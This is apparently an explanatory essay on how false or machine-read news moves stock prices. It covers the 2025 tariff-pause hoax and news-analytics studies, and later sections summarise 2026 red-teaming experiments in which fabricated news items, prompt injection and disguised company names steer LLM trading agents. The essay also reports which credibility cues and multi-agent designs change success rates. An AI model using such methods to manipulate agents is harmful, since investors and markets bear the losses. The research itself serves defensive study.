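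CME argues that this exaggerates the problem, because firms were replacing filled quotes faster than usual. Its figures for price impact support the argument. Around the market's opening, a second with $59 million of trading had a price range of 0.054% in the week of 7 April, compared with 0.021% in the week of 17 March, so the range was 2.6 times as wide, not four times. If the same ratio held over ten minutes, which is a rough assumption, the buying that lifted the S&P 500 by 5.8% would have lifted it by a little over 2% in mid-March.

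The other condition is demand for good news. Investors who had sold short had to buy if prices rose, to limit their losses, and Hammer Capital's post ended with a reference to this forced buying, "Mother of all squeezes incoming". Many other investors were already hoping that Trump would delay the tariffs due to take effect on 9 April. "They were crying out for some relief and some good news," the investment strategist Dan Moroney told RTÉ.

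Prices were moving sharply even without a false report. On Tuesday 8 April the S&P 500 fell 6.8% from its high to its low, according to Axios' *Stock market volatility brings on more volatility* (2025), but that fall took place over a trading day. Without the false headline, it is hard to explain why prices rose 6% in ten minutes as it spread, then reversed once people doubted it.

### The real pause

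On 9 April, Trump announced a 90-day tariff pause for most countries and raised the tariff on China to 125% (Ordoñez, 2025, *Trump says he will pause tariffs for 90 days*). A 10% tariff remained on the countries covered by the pause. The S&P 500 closed up 9.5% and the Nasdaq Composite 12.2% (O’Hare, 2025, *A helpful tariff pause but not a solution for the uncertainty*).

The announcement matched the false headline on the length of the pause and the exception for China. The headline was still false, because it attributed to Hassett something he had not said. Its author did not necessarily have inside knowledge. Ackman had suggested the 90 days, and China had just announced tariffs of its own, so its exclusion from the pause was easy to guess. Czopek found no credible report that the administration had publicly considered a pause before 9 April, though officials may have discussed one in private.

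A plausibility check would probably have passed the headline, because a pause in tariffs contradicted only earlier statements by a president who often changed course. Lyft's typing error, by contrast, was inconsistent with the company's other figures. The size of the rally was also reasonable, at nearly 6% for a pause under consideration compared with 9.5% for an actual pause. A narrower check of whether Hassett had said the words would have worked.

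The White House's denial was right about Hassett but a poor guide to policy. The S&P 500 finished 9 April about 4% above the peak of Monday's false rally, so an investor who bought at that peak and held was in profit two days later.

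## How fast markets respond to text read by machines

People and software read the same headlines during the false tariff rally of April 2025, and no public record separates their trades. Ordinary news poses the same problem. Measuring the effect of software separately requires similar news items that software read differently, and mistakes in a commercial product provided them.

### Mistakes that worked as an experiment

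RavenPack sells news analytics for articles on the Dow Jones Newswire. Its software gives each company mentioned in an article a relevance score from 0 to 100 and a sentiment score on which 50 is neutral. Subscribers receive the scores about 0.3 seconds after the article. RavenPack recommends that they ignore articles with a relevance score below 90. A bank that only advises on a takeover typically gets a relevance score of about 20.

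The product went live in April 2009, and RavenPack later got better at recognising companies and judging relevance. RavenPack also ran each new version on old articles, back to 2004. Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2015), in *First to “Read” the News*, could therefore compare the scores traders received at the time with the September 2012 version's scores, which they assumed were more accurate.

| Type of article | Relevance traders received | Later, better score | Expected price response |
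|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | High | High | Fast and lasting |
| Missed | Low or none | High | Slower |
| False alarm | High | Low | Fast, then a reversal |

The main comparison is between flagged and missed articles. Both were relevant news, but only the flagged ones gave subscribers' programs a signal to trade on. For the period when the product was live, the sample contains 314,570 flagged articles and 7,342 missed ones, counting an article once for each company it concerned.

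The old software may have missed articles for a reason that would also slow down a human reader, such as an unclear headline. The scores for older articles make it possible to check this. No trader had those scores before April 2009, so any difference in how prices responded to the two groups of articles before then would have to come from the articles themselves. Von Beschwitz and colleagues found almost no difference in that period, but a gap appeared when the product went live.

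### The first five seconds

Five seconds is long enough for a program to trade on an article and too short for a person to read it and decide. Two minutes gives people time as well. Von Beschwitz and colleagues measured how much of the price movement came early:

speed = |early return| / (|early return| + |later return|)

The early return covers the time from one second before the article to five seconds after it, and the later return covers the rest of the two minutes. If a price moves by 1 basis point (0.01%) early and another 4 basis points later, the speed is 20%.

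The average was 13.2%, and the flag raised it by 1.3 percentage points, or about a tenth. Trading also came sooner, with the flag adding 0.5 percentage points to the average 5.8% of the two minutes' volume that fell in the early window. In a direct comparison of the periods before and after the launch, the effect on price speed held up well, but the effect on volume was only borderline.

Prices also moved in the direction of RavenPack's sentiment score. In the simplest version of the test, they moved 0.53 basis points in the early window after a flagged article and 0.12 after a missed one, though the second figure is not clearly different from zero. Before the launch, the figures were 0.50 and 0.42, so the gap widened because the early response to missed articles shrank while the response to flagged ones barely changed. Perhaps subscribers gave less attention to articles the product missed.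 Alternatively, early responses to all news may have weakened after the financial crisis, and the flags may have offset that decline for the articles they covered.

Liquidity fell. The researchers measured the effective spread, which is how far a trade's price lies from the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. They divided the spread just after the article by the sum of the spreads before and after, so 0.5 means no change. The flag raised this ratio by 0.013, which is a widening of about 5% if spreads would otherwise have stayed the same. A second measure, the price move per dollar traded, rose by about 6% by the same calculation. The likely reason is that firms posting quotes protect themselves against faster readers.

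This half of the study is weaker because both liquidity measures also rose slightly before the launch, though not significantly. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the difference between the two periods at 1.7 standard errors for the spread and 0.9 for the other measure, both below the level of about two usually needed for a clear result.

If the loss of liquidity is real, its effect depends on how strong the feedback already is. In the toy model of a feedback loop, a 6% larger price impact raises *g* from 0.5 to 0.53 and the total fall from 2% to 2.1%. If *g* is already 0.9, the same 6% increase raises the total fall from 10% to about 22%.

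Traders also seem to have adjusted to how well the scores had predicted returns. The early price response was stronger in industries where RavenPack's sentiment scores had predicted two-minute returns well over the previous six months. An increase of one standard deviation in that record made the effect 57 to 100% larger, depending on how finely the researchers divided the industries. This is sensible, but it means an error will probably do the most damage when it comes from a source with a good record.

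All these figures cover one product, RavenPack. If a rival's software caught an article that RavenPack missed, prices would have responded quickly anyway, and the measured gap would shrink. The total effect of machine reading was therefore probably larger than the measured gap.

### Half a cent on a $100 share

In the false alarms, software signaled traders to act on news that hardly concerned the company. In the early window, prices moved about 0.5 basis points further in the direction of the sentiment score than they had after similar articles before the launch. That is half a cent on a $100 share. The AP tweet moved the S&P 500 nearly 200 times as far in percentage terms.

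In the study's graph, the move begins to reverse after about 30 seconds, roughly when a fast human reader could have worked out that the article was irrelevant, and most of it is gone after two minutes. The regression is less conclusive. Before the launch, prices drifted about 1.5 basis points further in the direction of the news after the first five seconds. After the launch, this drift was 0.6 basis points smaller. That difference would cancel the extra early move, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out the possibility that there was no reversal.

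*Inaccurate News Analytics*, an article from CAIA, an association of investment professionals, quotes the 2018 version of the study, which calls the market "quite resilient" to such errors. The article adds that the correction need not come from people, since 30 seconds is plenty of time for a better program to trade against the mistake.

Half a cent is an average, so it could include rare large moves. Even after relevant articles, the median price change in the early window was zero. If one false alarm in 20 moved a price by 10 basis points and the rest had no effect, the average would also be 0.5 basis points. The sample also excludes shares priced below $1 and shares with a gap of 10% or more between buying and selling prices. The same orders would probably have moved the prices of those shares further.

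The bigger problem in applying the result to false news is that these articles were not false. RavenPack's software had misjudged who they were about, and anyone who opened one could see the mistake. Rereading the forged Emulex release would only have turned up the same fraudulent claims, and software that scored it as highly relevant and very negative would have read it correctly. So the study supports the view that ordinary misreadings do little harm, at least when one vendor makes them, but it does not measure the harm a convincing forgery can do.

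The benefit of faster reading is modest too. Ten seconds after a flagged article, prices had made 35.7% of their two-minute move, compared with 28.4% before the launch, and by 60 seconds the difference had disappeared. Some of the increase may have come from other changes in trading over the same years. Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2015), in *First to 'read' the news*, a column for general readers, called the advantage of news analytics "fairly earned" because the software works from public news. They argued that only price distortions would justify regulators stepping in. They left open whether getting accurate prices slightly sooner is worth the loss of liquidity.

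The effect was largest for companies' own press releases. The 2018 version of *First to "Read" the News* attributes this to press releases being timelier and easier for an algorithm to interpret. The published version (2020) instead credits the software with a particular skill at "seeing through" positive spin. Either way, machines had the most influence on prices in a kind of text that companies control and now often draft with AI.

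### When the text is a single number

Software has to work out whom an article concerns and whether the news is good, but it only has to compare an economic statistic with a forecast, as in the Chevron example.

The University of Michigan surveys American households and publishes an index of consumer sentiment. From 2007, the data company Thomson Reuters sent it to a small group of paying clients at 9:54:58 and to its other clients at 9:55:00. *Early peek advantage?* (Hu, Pan and Wang, 2017) examines how this affected E-mini futures on the S&P 500 between January 2009 and June 2013.

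On release days, 2,855 contracts traded in the second beginning at 9:54:58 and 398 in the next, compared with an average of 87 per second on days without news. When the index was well below forecasts, the price fell by 10.4 basis points in the first second, with about 89% of the fall in the first 200 milliseconds, and did not move significantly in the next second. On days with good news, the price rose by 6.9 basis points, with 85% of the rise in the first 200 milliseconds. RavenPack could not deliver its scores for an article that quickly.

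By 9:55:00 the price had stopped drifting, so clients who got the number then could neither profit from it nor lose by trading at that moment. Hu and colleagues concluded that the early release made the market more efficient. They compared it with a survey of service companies by the Institute for Supply Management (ISM), which everyone received at once:

| Price effect of a typical surprise | First second | Next four seconds |
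|---|---|---|
| Michigan survey, early release | 8.26 basis points | −0.44, not significant |
| ISM services survey | 8.45 basis points | 3.07 basis points |

Thomson Reuters suspended the early release in July 2013, while New York's attorney general was reviewing it. After that, the Michigan number also began to cause a drift after the first second, so the earlier difference is unlikely to have come from the surveys themselves.

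But the fast buyers bought from people who were still selling at the old price. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Tiered Information Disclosure*, studied individual shares on Nasdaq and found that traders who took other people's quotes during those two seconds earned substantial profits. This is compatible with Hu and colleagues' finding, because an investor who waited until 9:55:00 got a fair price, while one whose standing order was taken at 9:54:58 lost money by trading at the old price. Hu and colleagues' more favourable view assumes that ordinary investors knew about the arrangement and stayed out of the market for those two seconds.

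A wrong number sent out this way would have had nearly its full effect within a fifth of a second. Thomson Reuters could not have corrected it in time to prevent the first trades.

### Company filings and the cost of being in a hurry

The SEC accidentally gave some traders a similar head start. Companies file their disclosures with the SEC electronically, and a contractor sent the filings to about 40 subscribers, often before they appeared on the SEC's public website.

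*Run EDGAR Run* (Rogers, Skinner and Zechman, 2017) examines Form 4 filings, in which directors, executives and large shareholders report their trades in the company's shares. The form has fixed fields, so a program can extract the buyer, price and quantity without interpreting much prose. Prices, volumes and spreads began to respond about 30 seconds before the public posting. Chicago Booth Review's *How high-frequency traders get an edge* reports that when subscribers to the SEC's data feed had no lead over the public, most of the response came exactly at the posting. This difference in timing is good evidence that subscribers or their clients were trading on the feed. After the study, the SEC agreed to end subscribers' early access.

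The response started 30 seconds early even though the average lead was only ten seconds, presumably because some leads were much longer. The researchers also timed the feed through only one subscription. Other subscribers might have received filings sooner, as Rogers, Skinner and Zechman (2016) noted in a related paper, *The role of the media in disseminating insider-trading news*.

Jackson, Jiang and Mitts (2014), in *How Quickly Do Markets Learn?*, reached a very different figure from the same accident. They studied 140 types of filings, including reports of major corporate events, between June and October 2014. Prices barely moved in the first 100 seconds or so after the early release, and took five to six minutes to reflect half the information.

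Part of the difference arises because Rogers and colleagues timed the start of the response, while Jackson and colleagues timed its halfway point. Jackson and colleagues' sample also leans towards filings that were slow to be posted publicly, because studying early trading required at least one trade before posting. Only 3,394 of 42,619 filings met that condition. Their median delay before posting was 151 seconds, compared with 22 seconds for the rest.

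The traders may also have been slow on purpose. A trader who expects to have the news before others for several minutes can buy in small pieces to avoid pushing up the price, but one who expects others to have it in two seconds has to buy everything at once. Jackson and colleagues found that the pace depended more on the delay traders could have predicted than on the actual delay. *Trading Against the Random Expiration of Private Information* (Bolandnazar, Jackson and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the research, also found that prices adjusted more slowly when the expected delay was longer.

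A slow price response therefore doesn't show that software read slowly. A program may have processed a filing in a fraction of a second, then traded gradually over the next five minutes to avoid revealing its information.

### Federal Reserve minutes and language models

The minutes of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate meetings are harder for machines to interpret because they run to many pages of prose, and readers can't tell from any single number in them whether the news is good for shares.

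In *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (2024), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) compared how US share prices had moved 15 seconds and 15 minutes after the Federal Reserve released the minutes of its meetings. The two movements were apparently unrelated in earlier years, but from 2017, which the IMF linked to the arrival of LLMs, they more consistently went in the same direction. Nobody can read the minutes in 15 seconds, so this suggests that software had become better at interpreting them.

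The evidence for a link to LLMs is weaker than it appears. Researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022, so for much of the period LLMs were not in wide use. Ordinary news analytics also improved over those years. The Fed publishes minutes eight times a year, so there were only about 60 releases between 2017 and the IMF's report. Unlike the RavenPack study, the comparison has no group of similar texts that the software missed.

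Agreement between the two movements does not prove that the first one was right. If programs buy within seconds and others then buy because the price is rising, this feedback loop will leave the market up 15 minutes later, just as an accurate reading of the text would.

The IMF found in 2024 that trading firms were not yet widely using sophisticated AI to build agents that trade on their own. More often, AI produced a signal for an existing system, and a human trader might make the final decision. Such a signal can still move prices within seconds if the system trades automatically. Since then, some AI agents have begun managing real money.

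This is how the language model in Feng and colleagues' 2026 system compares with the older figures:

| What happens | Time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Prices make most of their first-second move on the Michigan number | 0.2 seconds | Hu and colleagues |
| RavenPack's scores for an article reach subscribers | 0.3 seconds | Von Beschwitz and colleagues |
| A language model answers questions about a news item | up to 1.84 seconds in 95% of cases | Feng and colleagues |
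| Prices make 36% of their two-minute move after a flagged article | 10 seconds | Von Beschwitz and colleagues |
| Price moves after false alarms begin to reverse | about 30 seconds | Von Beschwitz and colleagues |
| Prices reflect half the information in an early filing | 5 to 6 minutes | Jackson and colleagues |

An LLM of this kind is slower than the analytics of 2009 and would be far too slow to trade on an economic statistic, but it is still many times faster than a person reading an article. AI trading agents that gather information and deliberate before each trade work on slower cycles.

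Reading news faster may not have helped much in Feng and colleagues' own data, where the LLM's scores barely predicted returns after publication. Faster traders may already have acted, but many of the items were old news, so reading them quickly would have given no advantage.

### Old news in new words

Old news can move prices. Paul Tetlock (2011), in *All the News That's Fit to Reprint*, measured the staleness of a story by how closely its wording resembled that of the previous ten stories about the same company. Prices responded less to stale stories than to fresh ones. But the response to stale stories tended to reverse over the following week, which suggests that some investors had mistaken old information for new.

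Jackson and colleagues found something similar in company filings. When subscribers had a filing more than 100 seconds before the public did, 20 to 30% of the price move after the public posting reversed within four days. With shorter delays there was no reversal. The public apparently traded as though the information were new, without knowing that others had already acted on it.

A response to old news is not always a mistake. Rogers and colleagues (2016) found that when Dow Jones covered insider trades, prices and volumes responded within minutes, although the filings were already public. Some investors had probably not seen the filings, so the story was new to them, and their trades could have made the price more accurate.

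In *When Can the Market Identify Old News?*, Anastassia Fedyk and James Hodson distinguished reprints, which copy one earlier story, from recombinations, which take material from several. In an experiment, finance professionals were more likely to mistake recombinations for new information. In data from Bloomberg terminals, recombinations also caused larger price moves than reprints, followed by larger reversals. Responses to old news in general declined over time, but the difference between recombinations and reprints grew.

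Simple software has the same weakness because it compares a new story with earlier ones one at a time. Suppose a program treats a story as old if more than 80% of its sentences match a single earlier story. A reprint scores 100%, so the program treats it as old. A story that takes half its sentences from one article and half from another scores only 50% against each, so the program accepts it as new even though it contains nothing new. To catch it, the program would have to compare the story with both articles together.

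Even that fails when text is paraphrased. The invented headlines "Acme cuts profit forecast on weak demand" and "Acme lowers earnings outlook as sales slow" share only one of their seven words. LLMs routinely reword text this way, and an AI assistant asked for the latest on a company may draw on several articles, which is a recombination in Fedyk and Hodson's sense. LSEG's AI summaries of single company announcements are closer to reprints, but their wording may differ just as much from the original.

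The RavenPack study found small price distortions, but it left out any article about a company that had appeared in another article within the previous 15 minutes. Its results therefore do not show how rapid repetition of the same news affects prices.

A language model that compares meaning instead of wording could do better, but only if it has the earlier stories. In an extreme case of old news, a bankruptcy report that was nearly six years old cut United's share price by three-quarters.

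## Tests of AI trading agents with fabricated news

In the false alarms of 2013 and 2025, nobody outside the trading firms could tell which orders came from software that had read the false text. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers write the false text and record every decision. For *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) collected about 10,000 decisions by AI trading agents on 15 US stocks. In their main test, adding one fabricated news item changed 62% of decisions.

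### What the agent received and what counted as a change

The agent is about 130 lines of code that call GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. For each decision it receives a stock's daily prices and volumes, technical indicators (figures calculated from past prices), its current holding, its available cash and a block of news text. Its instructions are to follow price trends. It outputs a decision to buy, sell or hold, a number of shares, and the prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss. A small investor could run a similar agent. Robinhood, a US retail broker, began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts in 2026.

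Wang and Saxena first recorded the agent's decision on ordinary news, then added one false item and asked ten more times. They counted a change whenever the action or the number of shares differed from the first decision. In 95% of the changes, the action itself was different. Without a false item, the decision stayed the same in all 150 repeat runs, so random variation in the model's answers doesn't explain the changes.

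This count includes changes that a forger would not want, but those were rare. In a second test, which used false reports of 22 types of event, the new decision matched the direction of the false news in 474 of 543 cases, or 87%.

Counting changed decisions misses some of the agent's weaknesses, because an agent that already plans to sell would still sell after reading false bad news. When Wang and Saxena gave the agent an existing holding, it planned to sell anyway, and false items changed none of its decisions. For a similar reason, a false report of good earnings changed 71% of decisions, while a false report of bad earnings changed only 22%. Most of the agents held no shares, so bad news often left them doing nothing, as they would have done without it.

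The main test used 25 false texts of five kinds. Reports of a specific event at the company changed 79% of decisions, while vague claims about the market's mood changed 51%. Two of the event reports changed the decision on all 15 stocks every time. The stock mattered even more than the kind of text, with rates from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. Part of that spread reflects what the agent had already planned to do. On average, the false texts changed 68% of decisions for stocks it had planned to leave alone and 48% for stocks it had planned to buy.

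### Why false news worked better than false instructions

Wang and Saxena also tried *prompt injection*, text meant to override a model's instructions. It changed 14% of decisions. One of the four kinds targeted software tools that this agent didn't have, and the figure is 16% excluding that kind.

Their explanation is that prompt injection conflicts with the agent's task, while false news does not. The agent's job is to trade on news, so it is following its instructions correctly when it sells because of a false report about a company's management.

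The agent had no way to check whether a reported event had happened, so it relied on outward signs of credibility. In one test, Wang and Saxena kept a false claim the same but removed either the mention of a source or the wording that presented it as breaking news. Either edit cut the rate at which the claim misled the agent from 100% to 0%. Describing claims as unconfirmed cut the rate by 60 to 80%.

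The drop to 0% comes from only one claim about one stock, with five runs for each version. There is also some evidence against it. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu (2026) planted false articles in the news that LLM forecasting systems search before estimating the probability of an event. A single article pushed 56% of forecasts across the 50% line, and changing the publisher named in it made no difference. Both results could be right, since Lu varied the publisher's name, while Wang and Saxena removed the source mentioned within the claim.

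The agent's response depended on which company an item was about, and a false item about a different company changed only 7% of decisions. Wang and Saxena acknowledge that they never tested whether adding any block of text, even a neutral one, would change decisions, but the 7% result suggests that extra text alone has little effect.

The gap between 62% and 14% may not hold for other agents. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a team of agents based on GPT-4.1 on four large technology stocks and Bitcoin in early 2026. They made 10% of the source items false. Fabricated articles steered 19 to 22% of decisions to the action the researchers had chosen, and instructions planted in social media posts steered 24 to 30%. The difference is small enough to be chance, but fabricated articles did no better than planted instructions. Wang and Saxena's 14% may be partly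 due to the particular instructions they tried.

### Why a filter that sees only the text falls short

A filter meant to block false news before it reaches the agent cannot distinguish a forged report from a genuine one by text alone if both have the same form. For example, a forged report of an executive's resignation might match a genuine one, down to the mention of a source, and the text would not show whether the executive resigned.

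This can be put more generally. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of false reports that have wording *x*, and *q*(*x*) the share of true reports that have it. A filter blocks every report whose wording is in some set *F*. Then

share of false reports blocked = Σ *p*(*x*), and share of true reports blocked = Σ *q*(*x*),

with both sums taken over the wordings in *F*. If *p* and *q* are the same, the two shares are equal for any choice of *F*. A filter that blocks 90% of false reports then also blocks 90% of true ones. It can do better only where *p* and *q* differ, and a forger who imitates genuine news makes them more alike.

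Wang and Saxena's test of credibility signs supports the same conclusion. The features that made the agent act on a false report also appear in real breaking news. A filter that blocked every urgent report with a named source would stop the agent from trading on the news it most needs.

LLMs can partly distinguish fabricated news from genuine news. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) asked models that make forecasts from news to pick out fabricated articles. The models flagged 92 to 100% of the fabricated articles, but also 46% of the genuine passages overall (range 20 to 68%). A model can't check events from after its training data ends, so real news can look as unfamiliar as invented news. With one fabricated item among 1,000 genuine ones, a filter that performed this way would almost certainly catch the fabricated item but also block about 460 genuine ones.

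The argument applies only to filters that use only an item's text. A program that can also check an item's source, or compare the item with an independent feed, has information that the forger may not control. The text alone can be enough to identify a forgery if it contains something that genuine news doesn't, such as disguised characters in a company's name.

Adding ordinary news to the feed did not protect the agent either. In tests on three stocks, Wang and Saxena placed one false report among up to 240 other headlines, and the report still changed every decision. The other headlines were about the market in general, so they gave the agent no reason to doubt the claim about the company.

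### Larger models

Wang and Saxena replayed five of their strongest false texts to two larger OpenAI models, on five stocks with three runs each.

| False text | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific event (two texts) | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| Market mood | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| Technical indicators | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Agreement between several sources | 53% | 0% | 40% |
| Average of all five texts | 65% | 44% | 45% |

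GPT-4o and GPT-5 have nearly the same average but different weaknesses. GPT-4o nearly always acted on a false event but ignored the false indicators, which contradicted the real ones it had also received. GPT-5 acted on false events much less often, and they never changed its decision on the two stocks where it had planned no trade. However, it acted on false indicators more often than either of the other models.

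Most of the percentages are based on only 15 answers per model. The researchers had also picked the texts because they worked well on GPT-4o-mini, so the texts were likely to work somewhat less well on other models even if those models were no more careful.

A second comparison covered four models from three companies, using 12 texts and three stocks. In the main test, the false item appeared at the end of the news under a label that marked it as adversarial. In this comparison, Wang and Saxena also placed it at the top of the feed as an ordinary headline.

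| Model | With the label | As an ordinary headline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (OpenAI) | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 67% | 72% |

Claude looked immune with the label. The label and the position changed together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. But false news outside the test carries no such label, so the second column is more realistic, and the main figure of 62% for GPT-4o-mini is probably too low.

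All three companies have since released stronger models, which the study did not test. Even a stronger model can't verify an event from a single news item, but it might be more likely to wait or look for a second report if the trading system allows that.

### One model, a debate or an aggregator

Some trading systems divide the work among several LLMs. Wang and Saxena compared three such designs with a single model on eight stocks, using one false text of each kind. In each design, the same trader model made the final decision.

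| Design | Decisions changed | Compared with the design's own normal decision |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 75% | 75% |
| Three analysts debate as equals, then the trader decides | 74% | 84% |
| A news analyst reports to a risk reviewer, then the trader decides | 28% | 31% |
| Three analysts report to an aggregator, then the trader decides | 9% | 10% |

The first column counts changes from the single model's normal decision, so a design that rarely trades could score well without filtering anything. To check for this, the researchers also compared each design with its own decision on ordinary news, and the ranking stayed the same.

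In the debate, the analysts came to agree on the false claim after two rounds. The trader then acted on what looked like three opinions, the same mistake that people made with the tariff headline of April 2025. The aggregator instead weighed the claim against the analysts' other findings and passed on a cautious summary. The false claim still appeared in the analysts' or reviewers' text in every run of all three designs, and the better designs worked because the trader didn't act on it.

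Wang and Saxena don't say whether the aggregator's trader would act on a true report of the same kind. On ordinary news, the design made the same decisions as the single model for all eight stocks, but only one of those decisions was a trade. Its three analysts read the same feed, so together they had no more evidence than one model about whether an event had happened. A design that discounts a single alarming report will presumably discount true ones too, so the 9% may partly reflect caution. In another test, changing only the single agent's setting from aggressive to conservative cut the average rate on five stocks from 70% to 28%. But for the two stocks the agent had planned to buy, the rate fell from 100% to 70% for Amazon and rose from 50% to 70% for Tesla.

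Other studies found mixed results for the aggregator. In one design that Na and colleagues tested, a central model weighed the reports of three analysts. With GPT-4.1, false news steered this model towards selling in 5.6% of cases, compared with 0.7% when the analysts took a majority vote. When the aim was to make the system buy, false news succeeded in 44% of cases with the vote and 24% with the central model. On about 45% of the days in question, at least one of the other analysts already favoured buying, so one misled analyst was enough to complete a majority. Na and colleagues concluded that no design is robust in itself.

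Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, found more support for separating the analysts. They fed negative posts about Apple to trading systems replaying November 2021, and varied the share of false posts from 15 to 75%. A single agent ended the month with a return 5 to 6 percentage points lower than without the posts. In three designs that combined the analysts' reports through several coordinating models, the return fell by at most 2.4 points. Each analyst read a different source (social media, news or company accounts), so the false posts reached only one of them directly. The coordinators could therefore compare reports based on different sources, which the analysts in Wang and Saxena's design could not provide. The result covers one stock in one month, though a second small model produced the same ranking of the main designs.

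### Two figures that measure other things

*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) reported that altered headlines could reduce a trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points. The headlines described real events, but the researchers altered them in ways a human reader would not see. These changes either stopped the software from recognising the company or reversed the tone it detected.

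Rizvani and colleagues tested a system that traded ten large US stocks using a price forecast and a language model's score for each headline. With genuine headlines, it earned 19.2% over 14 months. They then altered the headlines about one stock on one day and reran the whole period, repeating this for every stock and day with news. They tested two kinds of alteration, which reduced the return by an average of 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points.

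The 17.7-point loss was the worst case and came from altering Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024. Altering Nvidia headlines the next day raised the return by 4.6 points. A changed trade affects how much money is available for later trades, so one day's error can grow or turn into a gain over the following year. The loss is measured over the full 14 months, so calling it "annual" is slightly inaccurate.

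Those results come from FinBERT, an older model trained on financial text. Disguising the company names changed the return by an average of 4.5 points up or down for FinBERT, 2.0 for GPT-5 and 0.5 for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. A small cleaning program reversed the disguise every time, although Rizvani and colleagues warn that other disguises would get past it. Of 27 finance professionals they surveyed, 24 thought it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could cause an AI system to make a wrong trade.

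The other figure comes from *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested an agent trading Bitcoin over 60 days in 2023. The researchers added false news every day and adjusted it according to how the agent had responded. The agent made a different decision on 16 of the 60 days (26.7%). Ren and colleagues describe this figure as the share of fake items that changed the trade, but *AutoRedTrader* defines it as a share of decisions. The agent usually made the same decision even though 69% of the items it retrieved were false.

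Liu and colleagues also altered the agent's own instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence, which an outsider posting false news could not do. Without that step, 14 decisions changed instead of 16. When the agent also received a summary of recent price history, 11 changed. With only 60 decisions, that drop could be a real improvement or chance.

| Study | False text | What the figure counts | Result |
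|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | One invented item for each decision | Decisions that changed in any way | 62% |
| Liu and colleagues | False items every day for 60 days | Days on which the decision changed | 26.7% |
| Na and colleagues | 10% of news articles replaced | Decisions steered to a chosen action | 19 to 22% |
| Rizvani and colleagues | Real headlines about one stock altered on one day | Return lost over 14 months | 3.2 to 3.7 points on average, 17.7 at worst |

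The first three figures are shares of decisions, but the agents received very different amounts of false text and the researchers counted different changes. The fourth is an amount of money relative to starting capital. The table therefore doesn't show that invented news is more than twice as effective as the Bitcoin method, or that 17.7 is a mild result compared with 62.

### Changed decisions and lost money

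Fabricated news can change an agent's decisions without losing money. Wang and Saxena simulated accounts with $10,000 and another $10,000 of borrowing. A false item of good news led the agent to place about $16,000 in trades. Across accounts trading six different stocks, repeating such items over two months left the agent $1,309 better off on average than it was without them, mainly because one of the stocks rose strongly. Repeated false bad news left it $309 worse off. In Na and colleagues' tests, fabricated articles changed about a fifth of decisions, but each attempt raised the value of a $100,000 account by $4 on average. In the Bitcoin test, one way of writing false news lowered the return only slightly, from 23.5% to 22.3%, and three others raised it to between 40% and 53%.

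So the percentages are a poor guide to an agent's losses. They measure how much control false text has over the agent, which is worrying even when the agent happens to profit.

None of these simulations lets an order move the price. Wang and Saxena replayed past prices, which the agent's trades did not affect, so the experiment could not produce a feedback loop. A single $16,000 order would hardly move a large stock, but many agents acting on the same news item could, since they would all make the same mistake at once, as *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) points out.

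Most of the models were also small and cheap. Wang and Saxena justify this choice by arguing that a private investor would want fast, inexpensive decisions on many stocks. That is reasonable for the accounts they simulated, but a professional firm could pay for a stronger model and several separate feeds, and could limit the size of each trade.

Wang and Saxena never gave the agent a genuine report that disputed the false one, which is probably the most important omission. They leave that test to future work. In real incidents a denial often comes within minutes, as it did for the AP tweet and the tariff headline, so an agent that decides once a day would usually have received the denial together with the false report. The 62% therefore applies best to the time before anybody has denied a story.

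## Simulated markets with many AI trading agents

The experiments with single agents replayed past prices, so no order could move the market. In another of their 2026 papers, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena let hundreds of AI agents trade one simulated stock whose price fell with each sale. When 400 agents received the same false headline, the price fell by almost 10% on average and by at least 5% in every run.

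### How three models traded on false news

Before building the simulated market, Wang and Saxena measured how three LLMs trade: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek's V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. They ran each model three times on each of 108 market situations. In each situation, the model held 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase or Exxon Mobil and could buy, sell or hold. The situations differed in how far the price had moved in the last five minutes, whether the holding was new or already down 3%, and whether there was a headline with an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

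After the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole holding. Without a headline, Luna never traded. DeepSeek tended to sell after a large fall if its holding was already at a loss, and did so in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6%. Gemini often bought after a fall if its holding was new, but sometimes sold if the holding was at a loss.

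Wang and Saxena then replayed four real hoaxes, including a 2022 tweet from an account impersonating the drug company Eli Lilly. The table shows the share of decisions in which each model sold.

| Hoax | DeepSeek | Gemini | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet, 2013 | 99% | 96% | under 4% |
| Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 25% | 97% | 0% |
| Pentagon explosion, 2023 | 99% | 90% | under 4% |

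Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on the AP tweet and the Pentagon report, and 307 of those replies mentioned that the item needed confirmation. That caution was reasonable, but Luna usually sold on the SEC headline, which named no source. It may have rated an explosion in Washington as less relevant to Microsoft than an accounting investigation. It may also have recognized the two hoaxes from its training data, since they were widely reported.

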